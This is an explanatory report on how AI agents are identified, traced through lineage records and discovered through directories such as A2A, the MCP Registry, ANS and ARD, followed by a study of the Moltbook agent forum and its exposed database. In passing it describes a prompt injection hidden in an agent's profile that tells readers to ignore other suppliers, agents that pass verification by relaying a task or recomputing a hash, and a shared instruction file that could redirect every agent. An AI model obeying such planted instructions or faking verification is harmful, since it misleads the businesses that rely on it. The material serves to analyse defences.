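The issuer verifies the model only when it issues credentials, so Keller Cables could replace the model afterwards if the new one could do the small task. An agent could also forward the task to a more capable agent and return its answer. Comparing conversations would reveal July's memory wipe if the technician had deleted the conversation too. But an agent with a stored log could compute the correct hash even if its model never read the log.

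### Agents that live for seconds

A 13-second check is reasonable before a €1,040 order, but many agents run for less time than that. Otsuka and colleagues note that some start, perform a single task and stop in less time than an ordinary login session lasts. They argue that authentication must therefore confirm what a temporary program is and link it to the person or organisation it works for, instead of recognising a lasting individual. On this view, authentication shouldn't aim to give each agent a persistent identity.

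This is a good argument against registering every instance, since an agent that runs for five seconds would be gone before a 15-second registration finished. It is a weaker argument against lasting records, because short-lived agents can take actions with lasting effects, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out. The workshop's payment agent might exist for three seconds, and a dispute over the €520 it sent might begin three weeks later. Someone would then have to find out which agent paid and who authorised it. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), drawing on a meeting of 25 specialists that August, want an ID system that works whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

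One solution is to derive short-lived identities from a lasting one. In *AESP* (2026), a protocol for transactions by agents, the owner holds one secret, called the root. A fixed formula combines the root with an agent's number to produce that agent's key pair, and a hash of the public key becomes part of its DID. The same root and number always give the same keys, so the owner can recreate a lost identity.

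Keys from the same root look unrelated to outsiders, so a short-lived agent also needs a signed statement from its parent, like the grant that the purchasing agent gave the payment agent. To save time, a supplier could look up the parent's DID once and then check only signatures for each new agent. Ramil and colleagues suggest that verifiers in their own system similarly store results for a short, fixed period. The main danger is theft of the root, which would let the thief recreate the keys of every agent derived from it. The identity also belongs to the agent's number rather than to a particular instance, so the DID would stay the same if the workshop ran a different model as agent number 7 tomorrow.

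Some agents don't need a public identity. Flanagan asks what information a service needs about a sub-agent. A sub-agent that compares cable prices within the workshop's own system can remain anonymous, but the one that sends €520 to a stranger can't.

### What lineage records would have to contain

A link to its parent may be enough to identify an agent that does one job and stops, but not a copy that goes on to develop separately. Engineers distinguish cloning, which produces an identical copy of an agent, from forking, which starts a separate version, and merging, which combines two or more agents into one.

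*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), a design for personal agents, treats the result of each of these operations as a new agent with its own identity, keys, memory space and list of permissions. By default, the new agent does not receive its parents' credentials, signing keys or private conversations. Under this rule, the second Keller Cables agent would have had its own key from the start, and the workshop could have seen which copy sold it the cables.

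A useful lineage record would contain at least:

- The IDs of the new agent and its parents, how it was made, and when.
- What it started with, including its model, instructions, tools and any inherited memory. Hadfield and colleagues propose an "agent bill of materials" that lists an agent's models, its provider and the tests it has been through.
- Every later change to these parts, signed by whoever approved it.
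- Its operator, the person or process that authorised it, and the scope and expiry of its permissions.
- Enough evidence to reconstruct its actions after it has stopped.

Such records would help others learn from incidents involving an agent's relatives. Chan and colleagues suggest that an incident involving an ancestor may be relevant to its descendants, and sometimes the other way round. If one copy of the Keller Cables agent obeyed instructions hidden in a web page, the other copy would probably do the same.

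Lineage records are better at proving that two agents are connected than at revealing a connection someone wants to hide. If the parent has to sign the record, an impostor can't claim descent from a respected agent. But Keller Cables could copy its agent's files, generate a new key and present the copy as a new agent with no parents. Chan and colleagues mention that a deployer could look for hidden copies by comparing what the same user enters into different instances, but they consider this invasive and perhaps appropriate only when the stakes are high. The workshop would be wise to treat any agent without a lineage as unknown and keep the first order small.

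## How do agents find one another?

The bicycle workshop can check a supplier's keys and credentials only once it knows which supplier to check. In the examples so far, Keller Cables made the first approach. If the purchasing agent had to find a seller of 400 brake cables by itself, it would depend on six steps:

1. Keller Cables publishes a profile of its sales agent.
2. A directory or search service adds the profile to its index.
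3. The purchasing agent searches the index for agents that sell brake cables.
4. It looks up the network address of an agent in the results.
5. It verifies that the profile and the address belong to Keller Cables.
6. It connects to the agent, using a protocol that both of them support.

Different projects handle different steps in finding an agent, and several compete to handle the same step. Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* (2026) found in April that the field had not settled on one protocol. Agent Community has a stake in the outcome, since it maintains one of the competing standards and is organising a bid for the internet domain .agent.

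### The Agent Card

Google's Agent2Agent protocol handles the first step with a file called an Agent Card. An abridged card for Keller Cables might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Keller Cables Sales Agent",
  "description": "Sells brake and gear cables to bicycle workshops.",
  "version": "2.3.0",
  "provider": { "organization": "Keller Cables" },
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    { "url": "agent.keller-cables.example/a2a",
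      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0" }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain", "application/json"],
  "skills": [
    { "id": "quote-cables",
      "name": "Quote for cables",
      "description": "Gives a price and delivery date for an order.",
      "tags": ["bicycle", "brake cable", "wholesale"] }
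  ],
  "signatures": [ { "protected": "...", "signature": "..." } ]
}
```

The `supportedInterfaces` field gives the address for messages, the message format and the protocol version. Despite its name, `capabilities` covers optional features of the protocol, such as sending a long answer in pieces. The two `default` fields list the data formats that the agent accepts and returns. The `skills` field is the most useful for search, because a search service can match its descriptions and tags against a request. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, all of these fields are required except the provider and the signatures, so a valid card doesn't have to name the company behind the agent.

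To sign a card, the publisher puts it into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no stray spaces, so that every copy of the card produces the same hash. The publisher then signs the result and adds the name of the key. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, the buyer's software can fetch that key from an address included with the signature.

A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the holder of the key signed it. This is most useful when the card comes from a directory or a stored copy instead of Keller Cables' own website. AG2, a toolkit for building agents, can check cards from those sources too. But a forger could write a new card, sign it with a new key and include the address of that key. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a post on the blog of the software vendor API7, points out that the buyer's side therefore needs its own policy on which signers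 to accept and where to get their keys. Even when the right signer has signed the card, the signature doesn't show that what Keller Cables claims about itself is true.

Agent2Agent puts the card at the same path on every website. A buyer that knows the address keller-cables.example can therefore find the card directly, but one that has never heard of Keller Cables needs an index to find it.

### A central list: the MCP Registry

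Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server, and the MCP Registry is a central public list of them. The registry lists tools rather than agents, but Keller Cables could offer its stock list and order form as an MCP server.

*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) describes a publishing process in which the publisher logs in through GitHub, a site where developers share code. To list a server under a name based on its web domain, Keller Cables would also have to place a code in the domain's settings, which only someone who controls the domain can do. The registry stores a description of the server and a pointer to its software, which is hosted on other sites.

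Apps and other directories copy the central list at intervals and serve their users from the copies, so users rarely search the list itself. The Model Context Protocol (2025) project expects these "subregistries" to rework the publishers' self-reported information for their users, and a company with strict security rules can run a private one. The central list is deliberately permissive. Its moderation policy provides for removing only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, and the project leaves security scanning of code to others.

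A listing in the registry shows little more than that the publisher controlled a certain account or domain. According to the registry's FAQ, publishers could not delete their own server listings, although the project was discussing a change.

### A company directory: Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Within a company, an administrator can decide which agents can find one another. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives agents identities in the system that many companies use for employees' logins. In the preview of its registry, administrators sorted agents into collections, and a search returned only the agents that those collections made visible to the searcher. Microsoft gives the example of a collection that lets human resources agents find only each other. A "global" collection made agents visible across the organisation, and a quarantined one restricted discovery. An agent without an identity could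 appear in results but could not run a search.

Microsoft soon replaced this arrangement. Its *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365* (2026) announced that the registry and collections pages would disappear from Entra on 1 May. *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026), also from Microsoft, gave companies until 15 June, about six weeks later, to re-register affected agents. Any they missed would then stop working. Topedia's *Retirement of the agentRegistry API and new licensing requirements* explains that the requirement applied to custom agents that had registered themselves through the old interface, and that the new interface requires an Agent 365 licence, which companies might not have had.

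Agent 365 now holds the list of agents, and Entra still manages their identities. An administrator who blocks an agent in Agent 365 also disables its Entra identity, according to the security company Semperis. If the administrator disables only the identity, the agent stays on the list but can't log in.

This degree of control suits a large company. It wouldn't help the workshop find Keller Cables, because neither administrator has authority over the other's agents.

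### Distributed directories: AGNTCY and NANDA

AGNTCY, an open-source project that Cisco started, spreads its directory over many servers. It moved to the Linux Foundation in July 2025 with Cisco, Dell, Google Cloud, Oracle and Red Hat as its first members. Singh and his co-authors describe the design favourably, but several of the co-authors work at Cisco.

Keller Cables would describe its agent's skills in a standard vocabulary, along with conditions such as cost and the tools it needs. The software turns this description into a record and computes its hash, which becomes the record's permanent name. The directory then stores links from each skill to the hashes of matching records, and from each hash to the servers that hold a copy of the record.

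These links are stored in a distributed hash table, an index split across many computers. A fixed rule determines which computers to ask for a given entry. The purchasing agent would look up "bicycle parts sales" to get a set of hashes, then use those to retrieve the records. The buyer's software then filters and ranks the records itself.

Because each record is named by its hash, the buyer doesn't have to trust the server that supplies it. If a server changed "brake cables" to "brake pads", the record would no longer match its name. A separate signature shows who published the record. This signature relies on Sigstore, a service for signing software. Singh and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that using Sigstore makes the system partly centralised.

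The NANDA Index, from a project with roots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, focuses on whether claims about an agent are true. Its profiles, called AgentFacts, can include verifiable credentials, so Keller Cables could support its claim to be a registered parts dealer with a statement signed by the chamber of commerce. But someone has to be willing to issue these credentials, and a chamber of commerce can confirm that a company exists far more easily than it can confirm that the company's agent reads orders correctly. The index also offers two routes to an agent's facts. This is meant to protect privacy, because a record of searches could reveal which companies are about to do business.

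### Names based on internet domains: Agent Name Service

Other designs build on the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as keller-cables.example into network addresses. The most detailed is the Agent Name Service (ANS), which came out of GoDaddy, a company that sells domain names. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, an April draft, set out how it works. Keller Cables would register its agent as follows:

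1. It sends a registration authority the agent's domain name, a version number, at least one address for messages, and a request for an identity certificate. It creates the private keys itself and never shares them.
2. The authority sends back a test value, which Keller Cables places in its DNS records or on its website. This shows that it controls the domain.
3. The authority obtains the certificates.
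4. It signs a record of the registration and adds the record to a public log. From then on, nobody can change the entry.
5. It returns the certificates along with some DNS records, which Keller Cables publishes.

The agent's full name is now ans://v1.0.0.sales.keller-cables.example. If the company changes even one line of the agent's software, or goes back to older code, it must register a new version with a new number. Under the draft, an authority should be able to handle at least 1,000 registrations an hour. If every agent changed once a week, that rate would support 168,000 agents, so a worldwide system would need many authorities or much larger ones.

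A certificate is a signed statement that links a public key to a name. Each agent has two. The server certificate covers the domain, like that of any secure website, and stays the same when the agent's version changes. The identity certificate covers the full name, including the version number. A private certificate authority has to issue it, because industry rules don't allow public authorities to certify names of this kind. When the purchasing agent contacts Keller Cables, it checks the supplier's server certificate and presents its own identity certificate, so each side can verify the other before they exchange messages.

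The public log is meant to catch a dishonest or hacked authority. If an authority registered a false agent under keller-cables.example, everyone, including Keller Cables, could see the entry. To make the log hard to falsify, its operator hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, called the root, remains. The operator signs the root. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies one neighbouring hash for each level, and anyone can use them to recompute the root. For a log of *n* entries, this proof needs log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up, so a log of a million entries needs only 20. A similar proof shows that the operator has added to the log without changing earlier entries.

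Buyers choose how much to check. At the "bronze" level, the purchasing agent checks only the server certificate. At "silver", it also compares the certificate with a fingerprint in the supplier's DNS records, and at "gold" it checks the log as well. A higher level means that the buyer checked more, not that the supplier is better.

The April draft opens with two problems that ANS is supposed to address, and it solves neither completely. In the first, a payment agent has to send $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent, but may be dealing with a fake on a look-alike domain. A fraudster who owns such a domain, for example keller-cable.example, could still register an agent there because they control the domain. The original design, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), had the registration authority check the legal entity behind each agent. The April draft makes company checks optional, although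 they can improve an agent's score with rating services.

The second problem is a supplier that passes a security audit and then changes its model without disclosing it. ANS requires a new registration for the change, but it can't detect a missing one. Its monitoring service compares the agent's DNS records and published profile with the log, and doesn't inspect the running software. The draft leaves proof of what is running to future work.

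On 10 November 2026, ANS became a Linux Foundation project. The Linux Foundation reports that eleven organisations support it and that a technical steering committee now develops the seven-document specification. The April draft expired in October, so some of its details may have changed. AGNTCY's directory can already verify ANS identities. In June, a Cloud Security Alliance review found that the reference version used mock cryptography for demonstration, according to CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name*.

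### DNS-AID and the size of a DNS record

DNS-AID, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in May, has a narrower purpose. Infoblox, a company that sells DNS services, first developed it to let organisations publish their agents in DNS without a central registry. An agent's name can include what it does, and a DNS record under that name gives the address to connect to. Courtney and colleagues see DNS-AID and ANS as complementary, with DNS-AID used to find an agent's address and ANS used to decide whether to trust the agent there.

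Both need several lookups before two agents can connect. In *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents*, Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single lookup could replace them. They work at Verisign, which runs the .com domain and would benefit if agents relied on DNS.

DNS works best when an answer is no longer than 1,232 bytes, since longer ones may get split up or need a slower connection. The researchers estimated that an answer describing an agent would take 1,026 bytes, or 83% of that limit. They based the estimate on 119,757 addresses of ordinary web services and the tool names of MCP servers, because too few agents are publicly available to measure. They allowed 108 bytes for the address (enough for 90% of the sampled addresses), 7 for the protocol and 494 for the agent's skills (19 tool names of 26 characters each). Signatures added 296 bytes, a certificate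 fingerprint 35 and the DNS format itself 86.

This leaves room for about 200 more characters of tool names, so a server at the 95th percentile, with 572 characters, would still fit, but one at the 99th, with 1,918, would not. The study measured only size, not speed or reliability. It also assumes the searcher has already chosen an agent. DNS is very good at finding the address for a known name, but the workshop doesn't yet know which name to look up.

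### Search across catalogues: Agentic Resource Discovery

Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) is meant to add the missing search step. Bu, Guha and Smith (2026), in *ARD Specification*, point out that many AI models choose a tool by reading the description of every available one, which doesn't scale. In Seethiraju and colleagues' sample, the tool names of a typical MCP server took up 49 characters. For 10,000 such servers, a model would have to read 490,000 characters of names on every request, before reading any descriptions.

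Under ARD, a separate search service does this work. Keller Cables describes its agent once, on its own domain. Any number of search services can index the description, and the purchasing agent sends one of them a request in a standard format. The service returns a short list. It can use information that a model wouldn't normally see, such as who the publisher is, how others have used the agent, and sample requests that suit the agent. It can also refer a searcher to other services.

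ARD covers agents, MCP servers and other tools, so it could sit on top of most of the systems above. A search tool called ANS Finder already implements it and passes its conformance tests. In August 2026 the specification was still a proposal, at version 0.91.

### Who can refuse, rank or remove an agent

These designs give different people power over whether a buyer ever sees Keller Cables:

| Design | Who can refuse or remove an agent | Who ranks the results | If the operator fails |
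|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | Registry maintainers; each subregistry for its own list | Apps and subregistries | Copies still work, but nobody can add or update listings |
| Microsoft | The company's administrators; Microsoft, by changing the product | Microsoft's software, within the administrators' limits | Agents may be unable to find each other or log in |
| AGNTCY | Each server's operator, for that server only | The buyer's own software | Other servers can supply the same records |
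| NANDA | The index operator; issuers can withhold credentials | The buyer or a search service | Buyers can still check facts they hold, but new lookups fail |
| ANS | The registration authority; the companies behind the domain name | Independent search services | Registered agents keep working until their certificates expire |
| DNS-AID | The companies behind the domain name | Nobody, as it has no ranking | Others can't reach the agent if its DNS provider is down |
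| ARD | Each search service, for its own index | Each search service | Buyers can switch to another service |

Every arrangement relies on intermediaries to some extent. The April draft of ANS identifies two chokepoints, the registration authority and the log, although the Linux Foundation (2026) described ANS in June as free of centralised control. If one organisation runs both, a hacker who broke into it could forge entries with no independent check. The draft's main remedy is to copy the log's root hash regularly to an outside ledger. The draft also left the rules on fees, name allocation and disputes for a later document, so Keller Cables couldn't yet know how to appeal if someone else registered a name it considered its own.

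Systems based on domain names also share the weaknesses of domain names. If Keller Cables forgets to renew its domain, buyers can no longer reach its agent, and the ANS registration authority will eventually revoke the agent's registration. That stops the domain's next owner from taking over the agent's identity, but an honest company could also lose its registration because it missed a renewal fee.

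How a search service ranks suppliers may matter more than whether it refuses to list them. A supplier that appears 300th in the results is in practice no better off than one that has been removed, and it may never find out. Under ARD, a service need not offer a list of everything in its index, so Keller Cables might be unable to tell whether a service had dropped it or ranked it low. AGNTCY avoids this problem by ranking on the buyer's side, but the buyer then has to do more work and gets less help in sorting good suppliers from bad ones.

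Microsoft's customers can block a harmful agent for a whole company in a single step, but on AGNTCY, every server with a copy of the agent's record would have to delete that copy.

### When an agent writes its own profile

Suppose the purchasing agent searches for "400 brake cables, delivered by Friday". Keller Cables' card offers "brake and gear cables for bicycle workshops", which is accurate. A competitor's card offers "brake cables in any quantity, always delivered by Friday, lowest prices guaranteed". If the search service ranks cards by how closely their wording matches the request, the competitor will probably come first, even if it has no cables.

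The competitor could also add tags for every bicycle part or split one skill into twenty, each worded to match a common request. If publishers write the sample requests that ARD services may consider, they can tailor those too. A language model may read the card, so the competitor could put a prompt injection in the description, such as an instruction to ignore all other suppliers.

Most checks in these systems concern who wrote a profile and whether it has changed. The MCP Registry checks the publisher's account or domain. ANS can put a hash of the profile in its public log. The hash would prove that the competitor promised Friday delivery, which might be useful in a dispute, but not that it could deliver by then.

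Four kinds of evidence bear more directly on whether a claim is true:

- Credentials from a third party, as in AgentFacts. An ANS profile can similarly refer to security audits.
- Trial tasks, like those that Xu and colleagues' issuer sets before it certifies an agent. They work for skills that a computer can test in seconds, but no quick test shows whether a supplier will deliver on time.
- Inspection of the software. Seethiraju and colleagues searched the source code of 62,739 MCP servers for declared tools and found at least one in only 21.7% of them. Their simple pattern search probably missed many, but it suggests that automatic inspection can't yet confirm most listings. An agent that runs on its owner's computers usually offers no code to inspect.
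- Records of past use, which lead to the problems of ratings and fake reviews.

For the workshop, the practical approach is to treat search results as a list of candidates. Its agent could ask three suppliers for written quotes and check their credentials, regardless of their search ranking.

### What developers actually use

Edwards compared GitHub stars, which developers use to bookmark projects, with software downloads and recent code changes, all as of 19 November 2026. The most heavily announced specifications were often not the ones in wide use. Developers had largely settled on MCP for connecting to tools and Agent2Agent for communication between agents, but identity and delegation had many competing approaches and no clear winner. Edwards runs two companies, Authrty and the digital-identity firm cheqd, and so has a commercial interest in presenting identity as an open problem. Edwards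 also found that Web Bot Auth leads on downloads, which is more credible because it runs against that interest.

MCP is well ahead of Agent2Agent in adoption. *MCP vs A2A in 2026* (Dubach, 2026) cites Anthropic's own count of more than 10,000 active MCP servers and 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits in December 2025. Agent2Agent had about 21,900 GitHub stars in February 2026, roughly 40% of MCP's total. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts Agent2Agent, reports roughly 25,000 stars and more than 150 supporting organisations for it.

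The naming systems are at a much earlier stage. In mid-June 2026, GoDaddy's reference code for ANS had two stars and two copies by other developers, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. The code was then less than six weeks old and the Linux Foundation had not yet announced the project, so these counts are weak evidence of how widely ANS is used today. An industry coalition formed around ANS quickly, before many developers had tried the code.

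Download figures can also overstate use, because automated systems fetch the same package again each time they rebuild a program. A company may also use MCP or Agent2Agent only among its own agents. None of these figures measures how often an agent has found an agent it didn't know through a public directory and then done business with it.

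## What happened when agents were given a social network of their own?

Directories can only put agents in contact. Moltbook, the Reddit-style forum that opened in January 2026, provides some evidence of what agents do once they are in contact, because well over 100,000 of them have written there in public. Its accounts are a simple version of the identities described so far, issued by the site and usable only there.

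### How an agent joins and takes part

Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that the programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It runs continuously on the owner's computer and can use the owner's email, calendar and other services. Owners extend it with "skills", which are text files explaining how to do a particular task, and Moltbook is one of these. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, describe how an agent joins:

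1. The owner installs the Moltbook skill, and the agent reads the instructions in it.
2. The agent registers by sending a single request to Moltbook's API, for which it needs no credentials. From then on it uses an API key to identify itself to the site.
3. The owner "claims" the agent by confirming an email address and publishing a post on X, formerly Twitter.
4. The agent adds Moltbook to its "heartbeat", a checklist that OpenClaw runs every 30 minutes by default.

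At each check-in, the agent downloads another file from Moltbook's server and follows it step by step. It looks at the feed, may comment or write a post, and then moves on to other things. A new post therefore appears because a timer went off and the checklist included posting, whether or not the agent had something to tell anyone. Agents aren't paid to take part, though the instructions encourage them to "be the friend who shows up".

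The rest of the design follows Reddit. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, comment on posts and other comments, follow one another, and vote content up or down. Each profile has a score called karma, and the feeds rank posts by votes. Humans may read everything, but only agents are supposed to post or comment, a rule that Moltbook has struggled to enforce.

### Accounts that a site issues and accounts that are keys

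Agents on Moltbook never see one another's API keys, so they rely on the site to put the right name next to each post. If the bicycle workshop's purchasing agent had met the Keller Cables agent there, the name Moltbook displayed would have been its only evidence that the same agent was writing each time. The claim post links the account to someone on X, but that person may be anonymous too.

A smaller forum for AI agents is called 1F916, after the Unicode number of the robot-face emoji. According to its front page, which Rheingold (2026) quoted in August, there is no login or account, and "the key is the citizen". Nothing stops a human from posting by hand, according to the same page.

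If a forum of this kind publishes a signature with every post, readers can check who wrote it without trusting the operator. The operator could still hide or delete a post, but could not write one in an agent's name. An agent could use the same key on other sites and keep its history. As is usual with bare keys, the forum can't restore an agent's identity if the key is lost, and the forum has no owner to contact if the agent causes trouble.

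### The exposed database

On 31 January 2026, three days after Moltbook launched, the news site 404 Media reported that an unsecured database let anyone take control of any agent on the platform. Moltbook went offline to fix the flaw and reset every agent's API key.

In February, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz reported finding a database key in the code Moltbook sent to visitors' browsers. Anyone with the key could read and change the site's live data. The exposed data included 1.5 million of the tokens that agents used to log in, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages between agents. Moltbook fixed the problem within hours of hearing from Wiz. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, had written on X that he "didn't write one line of code" for the site, which an AI assistant had built under his direction.

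An intruder could have impersonated an agent in two ways. With read access to the database, they could have copied an agent's token and posted with it, and Moltbook would have accepted the post as genuine. An intruder with write access could have added a post under any name, or reworded an old one, without needing a token. Other agents would have had no way to notice, because the database was the only record of who had written what.

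If agents had signed their posts, forged or altered ones would have failed the signature check. Signatures would not have protected the email addresses or stopped an intruder from deleting posts or changing vote counts. One advantage of central control was that Moltbook could replace every key at once. A forum where an agent's key is its account can't do that, although it also has no store of agents' secrets to lose.

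Another central weak point in Moltbook is the file that agents download at each check-in. Anyone who can change that file can give instructions to every agent that follows it. Signatures on the agents' messages would not prevent this, because the agents would still be writing and signing the messages themselves.

### Meta's purchase and the site since then

Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026 for an undisclosed amount and moved its team into Meta Superintelligence Labs. A spokesperson said the deal would open up "new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses". Before the purchase, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had said he didn't find Moltbook particularly interesting.

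The site is still running. By its own count, it had 2,895,874 registered agents on 6 June, of which humans had verified 206,839, or about 7%. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted 184,909 active agents up to 6 October. Zerhoudi and colleagues had already seen 120,852, about two thirds as many, by 9 March.

Posting has slowed as well. Agents wrote about 32,800 posts a day in the 40 days to 9 March. Subtracting that period's posts from the October total leaves roughly 13,600 a day since then. The comparison is rough because the two teams collected their data separately, and De Marzo and colleagues captured only about 85% of new posts from June onwards. Even after correcting for the missed posts, the later rate is less than half the earlier one. Many of the early posts were automated messages for creating cryptocurrency tokens, so conversation may not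 have declined.

### Five samples of the same site

Researchers could download Moltbook through its public API, and several began within days. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the first three and a half days. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) both use data up to 8 February. The other two samples are much longer.

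| Study | Period in 2026 | Posts | Comments | Active accounts | Posts with a comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 13,875 | 115,031 | 6,159 | 95% |
| Price and colleagues | 28 January–8 February | 20,040 | 192,410 | 15,083 | 93% |
| Li and colleagues | Launch–8 February | 290,251 | 1,836,711 | 38,830 posted, 18,285 commented | 81% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | 1,312,238 | 6,706,016 | 120,852 | 40% |
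| De Marzo and colleagues | 27 January–6 October | 4,189,979 | 19,617,496 | 184,909 | 44% |

The last column shows how much the data collection dates matter. In January almost every post got a response, but by March most got none. On 5 February, Moltbook changed its instructions so that agents checked in every 30 minutes instead of every four hours. Posts then multiplied faster than comments, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the share of posts with any comment fell from 90.1% in the week before the change to 32.0% in the week after.

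The datasets also differ in coverage. Price and colleagues have only about 7% as many posts as Li and colleagues for nearly the same days, even though Li and colleagues removed every post that appeared more than 1,000 times. Price and colleagues warn that they may have missed posts during busy periods. They could collect at most 100 comments per post and no replies to comments.

Third, the studies treated duplicates differently. Holtz kept them and found that 34.1% of messages were exact copies of others, and that seven templates made up 16.1% of everything agents wrote. De Marzo and colleagues removed 33,578 posts that bots had flooded with comments. These were only 0.8% of posts but held about half of all the comments collected. Removing a small number of threads can therefore greatly change an average taken over comments, while hardly affecting an average taken over posts.

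None of the researchers could tell which accounts had a human writing for them.

### Where Moltbook resembles human networks

Activity on Moltbook is very unequal, as it is on human sites. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone contributes equally and 1 if a single account does everything. Holtz put it at 0.839 for posts and comments combined. Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, collected 1.54 million comments and found that the median user had written only one. The busiest had written 120,969, or about 8% of the total. In the eight-month sample, De Marzo and colleagues also found a few accounts or posts far above the rest. Attention to a post faded with time much as it does among people.

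The agents were also closely connected. Holtz counted two agents as linked if one had replied to the other. More than 97% of the agents belonged to a single connected group, and two agents in it were on average 2.91 links apart, slightly closer than Facebook users in the early 2010s.

This resemblance is weak evidence of a social life. Holtz points out that many networks with no social content have the same properties. On Moltbook, a handful of agents that commented on everything would put all the others within a few steps of one another, even if nobody answered them. De Marzo and colleagues, however, see the resemblance as a possible sign of complex group behaviour. But some of the regularities they found at launch did not last. For example, the number of comments per post no longer follows the simple mathematical law that fitted the early data.

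Attention is harder to measure than activity. Price and colleagues found a Gini coefficient of 0.992 for upvotes, compared with 0.601 for posts, and calculated that the top 1% of accounts had received 97% of all upvotes. These figures may be unreliable because they include one post with 886,840 upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a maximum of 7,858 in a much larger sample covering the same days. Neither study explains the difference, but Moltbook may have corrected inflated counts or removed the posts before the later data was collected. In that data, the top 1% of agents still received 43.5% of upvotes.

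Comments are less concentrated than that. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all interactions. Sodano and colleagues found that 0.9% of users formed a tightly connected core. In their simulations, the network held together well when they removed users at random but was highly vulnerable to the loss of its best-connected members, especially those that commented on many others. A network like this depends on a few very active commenters, and their owners can switch them off.

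### Agents rarely answer back

The clearest difference from human networks is in mutual exchange. Reciprocity is the share of links that go both ways: if agent A has commented on something by agent B, has B ever responded to A? The three studies that measured it got very different results:

- Holtz found 19.7%.
- Zerhoudi and colleagues found 3.3%. Among 1,151,825 one-way links, there were 18,855 pairs of agents that had interacted in both directions.
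- Price and colleagues found 1.0%.

These researchers cite figures between 22% and 70% for human networks, and all three Moltbook figures are below that range. The comparison is loose because the 22% measures who follows whom on Twitter, not who answers comments.

Much of the gap between Holtz's figure and that of Price and colleagues comes from what they counted. Suppose the Keller Cables agent writes a post, the purchasing agent comments on it, and the two exchange ten replies under that comment. Holtz would count this as mutual, but Price and colleagues would not, because they recorded only direct comments on posts and the purchasing agent had written no post for the other agent to comment on. Their partial sample lowers their figure further, since a sample that catches one comment in ten will usually miss the response to any comment it catches. For this kind of reason, they describe their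 network figures as lower bounds.

The date probably explains some of the rest. Holtz studied a few thousand agents over a few days, when two of them could easily meet again. With more than 100,000 agents and a fast-moving feed, a second meeting was much less likely. Many accounts also didn't stay long enough to have one, so a persistent identity was of little use to them. In Price and colleagues' sample, 46.3% of accounts acted exactly once, and the median time between an account's first and last action was two and a half minutes. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of agents with at least five actions had become inactive at least two days before the study ended.

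Conversations were shallow in every early sample. Holtz counted a direct comment on a post as depth 1, a reply to that comment as depth 2, and so on. The average depth was 1.07, the maximum was 5, and 93.5% of comments got no reply. Reddit threads commonly reach a depth of ten or more once a conversation develops.

Zerhoudi and colleagues counted threads instead of comments, which makes their result less sensitive to spam. In 85.6% of threads with comments, no comment received a reply. Only 0.5% reached depth 3, although one reached depth 47. Agents did not comment in 91.4% of the threads they started, while Reddit users join in on roughly 30–40% of theirs. Moltbook's API made deep replies hard to collect, so the researchers later retrieved the full text of 7,243 busy threads, but they may have missed some exchanges in other threads.

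Later conversations may have improved somewhat. De Marzo and colleagues found that the distribution of conversation depths had one peak at launch but two over the longer period, which suggests that some discussions now go further than the typical early one.

The agents' comments often had little to do with the messages they answered. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a language model trained on human debates to classify how each comment related to the message it answered. It classified 64.6% of cases as having no argumentative connection and only 0.01% as disagreement. The model could have missed ways of disagreeing that are peculiar to agents, and a friendly remark doesn't need to contain an argument. Still, so little disagreement is unusual for a forum.

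Voting is different too. De Marzo and colleagues found that a discussion with ten times as many comments gets only about six times as many upvotes, while on Reddit the two grow roughly in proportion. They tested four possible reasons:

- Large discussions attract more downvotes.
- Votes depend on the author's reputation.
- Upvotes level off while comments keep arriving.
- Controversial threads attract replies instead of votes.

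The data ruled out all four explanations. Downvotes, for instance, made up only 0.31% of all votes. A general reluctance to vote wouldn't explain the pattern either, because it would reduce upvotes equally in large and small discussions. The cause is still unknown.

### Do agents influence one another?

Li and colleagues tested whether taking part in the network changes agents. They converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that posts on similar subjects had similar numbers, and then looked for change in three ways.

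One analysis compared the first half of each agent's posts with the second half, for every agent with at least ten posts. The differences were modest, and smallest for the most active agents. Agents didn't move in a common direction or towards the site's average.

The researchers then tested whether agents learned from votes. If they did, an agent's next posts should resemble its popular posts more than its unpopular ones. The researchers divided each agent's history into blocks of, for example, ten posts, and compared the best-rated and worst-rated 30% of each block with the next block. The agents moved no closer to their popular posts than in a baseline where the researchers shuffled the scores at random.

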